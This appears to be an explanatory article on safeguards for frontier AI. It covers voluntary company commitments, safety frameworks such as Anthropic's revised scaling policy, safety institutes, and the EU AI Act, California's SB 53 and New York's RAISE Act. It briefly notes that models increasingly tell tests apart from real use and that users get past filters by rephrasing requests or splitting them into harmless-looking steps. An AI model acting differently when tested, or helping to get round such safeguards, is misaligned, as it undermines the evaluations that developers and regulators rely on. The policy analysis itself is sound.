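# Binding and Voluntary Safeguards for Frontier AI, and the Network of AI Safety Institutes

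## What safeguards for frontier AI are and who asks for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, answering questions about chemistry and translating contracts. Governments have worried since 2023 that these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers of a power grid, or that a model might act outside its developer's control. To limit these dangers, companies make public promises, which no authority can enforce as such, and legislatures pass laws, which regulators and courts can enforce.

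The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, loosely describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The models at the frontier change over time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of them when the company released it in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. Laws need a more precise definition, so they often use the amount of computation that went into training a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Developers can estimate this total in advance, which makes it convenient for a statute, but it measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger the model poses. It may also be getting less informative, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from refining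 a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers, and the second of these adds nothing to the training total.

### Safeguards, frameworks and institutes

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a model from causing serious harm. One example is a content filter, a separate program that checks the user's message and the model's planned reply. It blocks the exchange if either looks like harmful content, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse, though filters require extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A developer can also change the model itself by removing dangerous material from the training data or by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

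Other safeguards do not change the model's behaviour. A company can vet its customers, or release a model to a few users before opening it to everyone. It can also protect the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. Withholding a model from release and halting its development are also safeguards, and they cost a company the most.

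No single measure is reliable. Users still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps that each look innocent. Developers respond by layering several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these layers work in everyday use, because companies differ widely in how much they disclose about them. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous ability.

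A safety framework is a developer's own document stating which risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. Most of the content sets out what the company will do if a model has a certain capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then apply safeguards and security controls. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must then halt development until its protections meet a higher standard.

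When OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-5, it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Several other developers took similar precautions with new models in 2025. OpenAI wrote the levels itself and also decided which one applied to GPT-5.

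Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and they set different thresholds. Under Meta's framework at the end of that year, the company would not release a model rated "High". Bengio and colleagues note that these documents typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are usual in aviation and nuclear power. A reader who sees a model rated "below High" therefore learns more about how that company classifies risk than about how likely a disaster is.

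An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded the best-known one in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also dropped the word "safety" from its name. Institute staff may test a model for abilities such as hacking before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Neither the British nor the American institute is a regulator, so if testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the government but cannot forbid the release. The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, both evaluates models and supervises the companies that provide them.

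### Four degrees of obligation

A developer has reasons to install safeguards, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But a month spent testing gives a rival time to release first. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment, and find that policymakers have little information about how companies test their models. So outsiders also ask for safeguards, with varying power to compel them.

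Voluntary promises are the safeguards with the least legal force. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight such promises and sets no penalty for breaking them.

A government can also make a request with no statute behind it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the federal government early access to their models. The order does not require them to, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, and it disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. But the government may also be a developer's customer, which probably gives the request more weight than its wording suggests.

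California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires a large developer to write its own safety framework, publish it on its website and put it into practice. The statute lists subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides most of what it promises under each.

Some laws specify what developers must do. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the material it used for training. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's rules on such models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

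The boundary between a company-written plan and a prescribed rule is less clear than these examples make it look. The EU Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Much like California's law, the Act lets companies decide much of how they address them.

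Whether a safeguard is binding is separate from how strict it is. "Binding" refers to what can follow a breach, while "strict" refers to how much the rule demands. The EU's requirement that providers summarize their training data is binding but demands little, since it requires some paperwork and does not by itself make the model any safer. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. That promise demands a great deal, but no authority can hold a company to it.

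Strict wording can also mislead. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company define its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it publicly explains why. A company could therefore keep its commitment by setting thresholds that none of its models was likely to reach. SB 53 leaves a similar gap, because even a lax framework can satisfy the statute if it covers the required subjects and the company follows it. But the law adds consequences for a company that doesn't follow the framework it publishes.

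Governments have relied on voluntary promises partly because a company can sign a pledge faster than a legislature can pass a law. Bengio and colleagues describe a harder problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Voluntary promises offered a way to start before anyone knew what a good rule would contain. At the beginning of 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

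### From promises to enforcement, 2023 to 2026

After the White House promises of July 2023, the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week, the first of their kind. Four major developers also agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute pre-release access.

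The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced two agreements between governments as well as the companies' promises. Ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which affirmed the importance of working together on the subject. The UK government announced at the close that a larger group of 27 nations had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. If governments agreed on the thresholds, companies would find it harder to set them too high to be reached, which was the weak point in the companies' promises.

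The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and they work on common methods for measuring what advanced models can do. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

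Laws took longer to become enforceable. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. However, the Commission could not investigate those providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

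A large developer that sells in both Europe and California may now have made promises at two or three summits, received a request from the US government, and become subject to two laws, all concerning the same model. What makes the developer comply, when breaking a promise carries no fine and the fine for breaking a law may be less than the revenue from an early release? Who can check compliance, when the developer holds the unreleased models and most of the test records? And what does a group of national institutes add, if its members can already test models in their own countries and none of its agreements can bind a developer?

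## How voluntary commitments work and how well they have been kept

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, are probably the most demanding joint promises frontier developers have made. The signatories included the large American developers as well as Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more names to the list by February 2025.

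### What the companies promised

Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also agreed to explain how it chose them and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It must monitor how close a model comes to a threshold and set out in advance what it will do if the model reaches it. The text published by the UK government adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

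The promise to stop depends on the developer's own assessment of whether the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. The developer should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", but nobody else has to agree with its conclusion, so a company that underestimates its model's risk can still keep the promise as written.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to report publicly on how they carried out their commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and each company decides for itself when this exception applies. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves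 no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed eight existing practices, which match the White House promises of July 2023 almost item for item. They include testing by outsiders, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and marking AI-generated images and sound. The 2023 document contained no thresholds and no promise to halt anything. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the commitment did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. Promises this vague are easy to keep, and an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken one.

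The most recent joint promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Published lists of signers differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, but the declaration remains open to new endorsements (Nichols, 2026).

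In Paris the developers agreed to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that it need not start. There are no deadlines or thresholds. On incidents, the signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise, which is new and has no such qualification, is to have mechanisms for shutting down models within the developers' control, including during training and internal use.

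### Why a company might break its word

Suppose two companies are about to release rival models, and each can either test thoroughly or skip the tests and release sooner. The table gives invented payoffs, with company A's first. A higher number means a better result for the company, counting both its profits and its own interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
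| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B tests, company A gets 3 points by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping earns A one more point whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by testing. A joint promise to test does not help by itself, because it does not change the payoffs.

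Now suppose that a company loses an amount *s* whenever it skips testing. If B tests, A earns 4 − *s* by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A earns 2 − *s* by skipping and 1 by testing. Testing is the better choice in both cases when *s* is greater than 1. With a loss of 1.5, for example, A would earn 2.5 by skipping and 3 by testing if B tests, or 0.5 and 1 if B skips. The loss could be a fine, or it could come from customers or staff leaving. It must be larger if outsiders miss some breaches, and must exceed 2 if they catch only half.

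The sanction also has to apply to both companies. If only A would lose 1.5 by skipping, perhaps because it has built its reputation on safety, then A tests, B skips, and A gets 1 while B gets 4. A company in A's position has good reason to want either a law that covers everyone or a way out of its promise.

Unlike the players in this game, real companies release model after model, so a company that cheats on one release may face a less cooperative rival on the next, if the rival finds out. The payoffs also omit harm to the public, and even if both companies test, they may test less than society would want. Most importantly, the result depends on the order of the payoffs. If customers paid enough extra for tested models, being the only company to skip testing might earn less than 3, and a company would test without any promise.

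Anthropic's chief executive argues that pressures of this kind are strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that commercial competition also pulls companies the other way. Amodei has a stake in this account and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where a small number of researchers can choose their employer.

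Customers may care less than Amodei hopes. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, expects banks, hospitals and governments to pay for externally validated models once a regulator requires validation, so their demand would depend partly on law. Investors also have mixed motives, because both a disaster and a late release would cost them money.

Companies may also keep promises to persuade legislators that no law is needed, but they have this incentive only while a law seems likely. In a February 2026 post about its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. By late November a law seemed more likely. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were building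 as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Meanwhile, the US government had been seeking promises from AI companies, and six signed a White House accord that autumn, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers can compare results. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that did not follow the codes.

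*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared companies inside Responsible Care with companies outside it, using the records of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and after joining, members reduced their pollution relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. This is what one would expect if some companies cared more about the reputation that came with membership than about improving. It does not prove that Responsible Care made any company pollute more, since companies chose whether to join and pollution was only one of the programme's concerns. King and Lenox could make the comparison only because a law required every large factory to report its releases in the same way, and nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

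The American nuclear industry had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The public does not see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums. INPO also has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the management, and the company's top executives soon left.

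The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the risk that an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may be in a similar position, but they lack two other conditions that INPO had. Most electricity companies at the time had regional monopolies, so an inspector from another company was not a competitor looking for secrets. INPO could also rely on the insurer and the regulator to make a bad grade expensive, and together they supplied a loss like *s* in the game.

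The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies have discussed forming a similar joint organization for the AI industry. Any such body would have to comply with competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down AI. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. An agreement on how to test models probably carries less legal risk than an agreement on when to release them, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of both.

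### How AI companies have scored

The most systematic check on the eight White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

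These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security that never mentions it would score zero, yet it might have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed description could help a thief. An average of 52 percent therefore means that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the rubric covered, not that companies broke half their promises. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies making public commitments should proactively disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

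Some shortfalls are easier to see. Some developers were reportedly slow to give the British institute the early access they had promised. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given these delays, it replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The Seoul promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is also easy to check. The March 2026 update of *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of Anthropic's framework, counts twelve companies with such a framework. Sixteen companies originally signed, so by that count at least four were more than a year late.

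A published framework may still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices more broadly. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade among eight companies, a C+. Both assessments compare companies with the assessors' idea of good practice, so a company could keep all its commitments and still score badly.

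### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Scores like these are weak evidence of what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Like OpenAI's framework, it tied stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Anthropic wrote in an early version that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

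This pledge always had exceptions. Williams and Freund found a footnote in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

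Anthropic had also adjusted a standard shortly before having to meet it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, the company narrowed that level's security requirements, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It no longer had to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. This may well be right, but Anthropic was changing a requirement that it had to meet itself.

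Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to maintain its existing protections, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is now among the recommendations.

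Anthropic's main reason is the problem in the game above. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its post on the change, Anthropic adds that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Some planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organization RAND, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

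Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less honest.

In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. The second promise amounts to "we will test if you test". If both companies in the game made this promise and could check on each other, each would get a payoff of 3. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such a situation has arisen.

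Anthropic also replaced some of what it removed with disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Independent experts must review a Risk Report only in certain circumstances, and Williams and Freund write that until this changes Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

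Outsiders disagree about how bad this is. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to a mildly favourable view. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

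That argument is a convincing defence of Anthropic's candour, but it raises a problem for voluntary commitments in general. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the pledge was never likely to stop a model from being trained, and its value lay in the public attention that breaking it would have drawn.

They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without disclosing more in return. OpenAI already had a similar exception. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026.

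In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". "Quietly" is a harsh word for the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. However, Williams and Freund found no explanation for some smaller changes, such as the removal of nuclear risks. The signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and a co-founder of the rival company xAI.

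*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The listing nonetheless raised over $81 billion, more than any previous listing. Some investors may have stayed away or paid less, but any effect was too small to prevent a record sale.

### A six-week delay and an abandoned deal

Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was from November to January, at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that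 advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic postponed one stage of training while its other research continued, so it may give up much of its lead over competitors and yet hardly slow the field.

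The shorter waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation that the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a pause's effect depends more on which activities stop than on how long it lasts.

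A company can also give up some secrecy instead of time. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to do so again in 2026. Ehsan, relying on a summary of other reporting, writes that the companies had begun drafting contracts before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons".

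Ehsan suggests possible obstacles to the deal. A rival with access to a model learns where its safeguards fail, and may be able to use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and someone suffered harm. A company that refuses outside testing never receives such a warning, so the more careful company takes on more legal risk. A rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage. None of this establishes why the deal failed. The plan also covered only models that were already public, so it could not have stopped a dangerous release.

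### The case for promises and the case against

Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the 2023 promises a good first step. The promises were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Anthropic's experience supports this last point. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to write such documents.

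Voluntary commitments can also produce specific safeguards. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, because staff had to treat them as a condition for launching a model. When the company tried to apply the policy's thresholds, it found that it could not do so reliably and revised the policy. If legislators had copied those thresholds into a statute in 2023, they would have had to amend the law to make the same change.

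However, Anthropic kept its pledge only while doing so was not too burdensome. It installed the filters at what it calls a reasonable cost, and withdrew the pledge to pause before it had to act on it. Voluntary promises also cover only the companies that choose to make them, and do little about the risk from the rest. Google and Meta, for example, signed in Seoul but not in Paris. A public promise can also do harm if it gives a company a reputation it has not earned, as happened with Responsible Care, or leads legislators to think they can wait.

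Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund replied in March that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would let the government block companies, including Anthropic, from releasing a model or from training or using it internally.

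## How binding duties are written

A federal law like the one Amodei proposed would have to specify points that a company can leave vague in a promise. Legislators must decide which developers a duty applies to, what triggers it and what it requires. They must also decide who fills in the details, because no statute can specify a good test for a model that does not exist yet. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have all made these choices for frontier AI, and all four let developers decide much of how they keep their models safe.

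### Two tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, sound, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

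Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider of such a model must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training material. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence and publishes its weights is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

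The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as dangers specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market, either because a model is widely used or because it could harm public health, security or fundamental rights. *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Training compute is only evidence of capability, so a model above the threshold may lack these capabilities and one below it may have them. The Commission may add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as the number of users.

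*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model reaches the threshold or it becomes known that it will. When notifying, the provider may also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in that tier.

Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although the Act has special rules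 for models already on the market by then. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but left the wording of Article 55 unchanged.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define "adequate" or "state of the art". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

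Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the central step is for the provider to compare its estimate of each systemic risk with tiers it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. The provider chooses how much risk it will accept, but it must choose in advance, so it cannot quietly change the limit in the week before a launch. It should release the model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

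The evaluation organization METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the chapter. It has parts on identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, estimating when future models will reach higher tiers, and safety and security measures. Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also agree to send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, whereas the Seoul commitments had no body to receive such documents.

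About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews.

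The Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties, while other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) summarizes the difference as legal certainty. But signing gives only limited assurance, because the Act grants a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are meant to replace the Code eventually.

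If Kaplan is right that the Code requires more than the law does, Meta can do less than the signatories and still comply with the law. Doing less is risky, because the officials who judge whether Meta's alternative is adequate will probably compare it with the Code.

### California's law

California's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

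The statute also covers a narrower range of harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Discrimination by a model, for example, could count as a systemic risk in Europe because it affects fundamental rights, but SB 53 does not cover it.

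A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability could become catastrophic, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

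When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework.

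SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that SB 1047 would have created new liability for harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. SB 53 has none of these provisions and puts duties only on developers.

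### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature to replace most of the text, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

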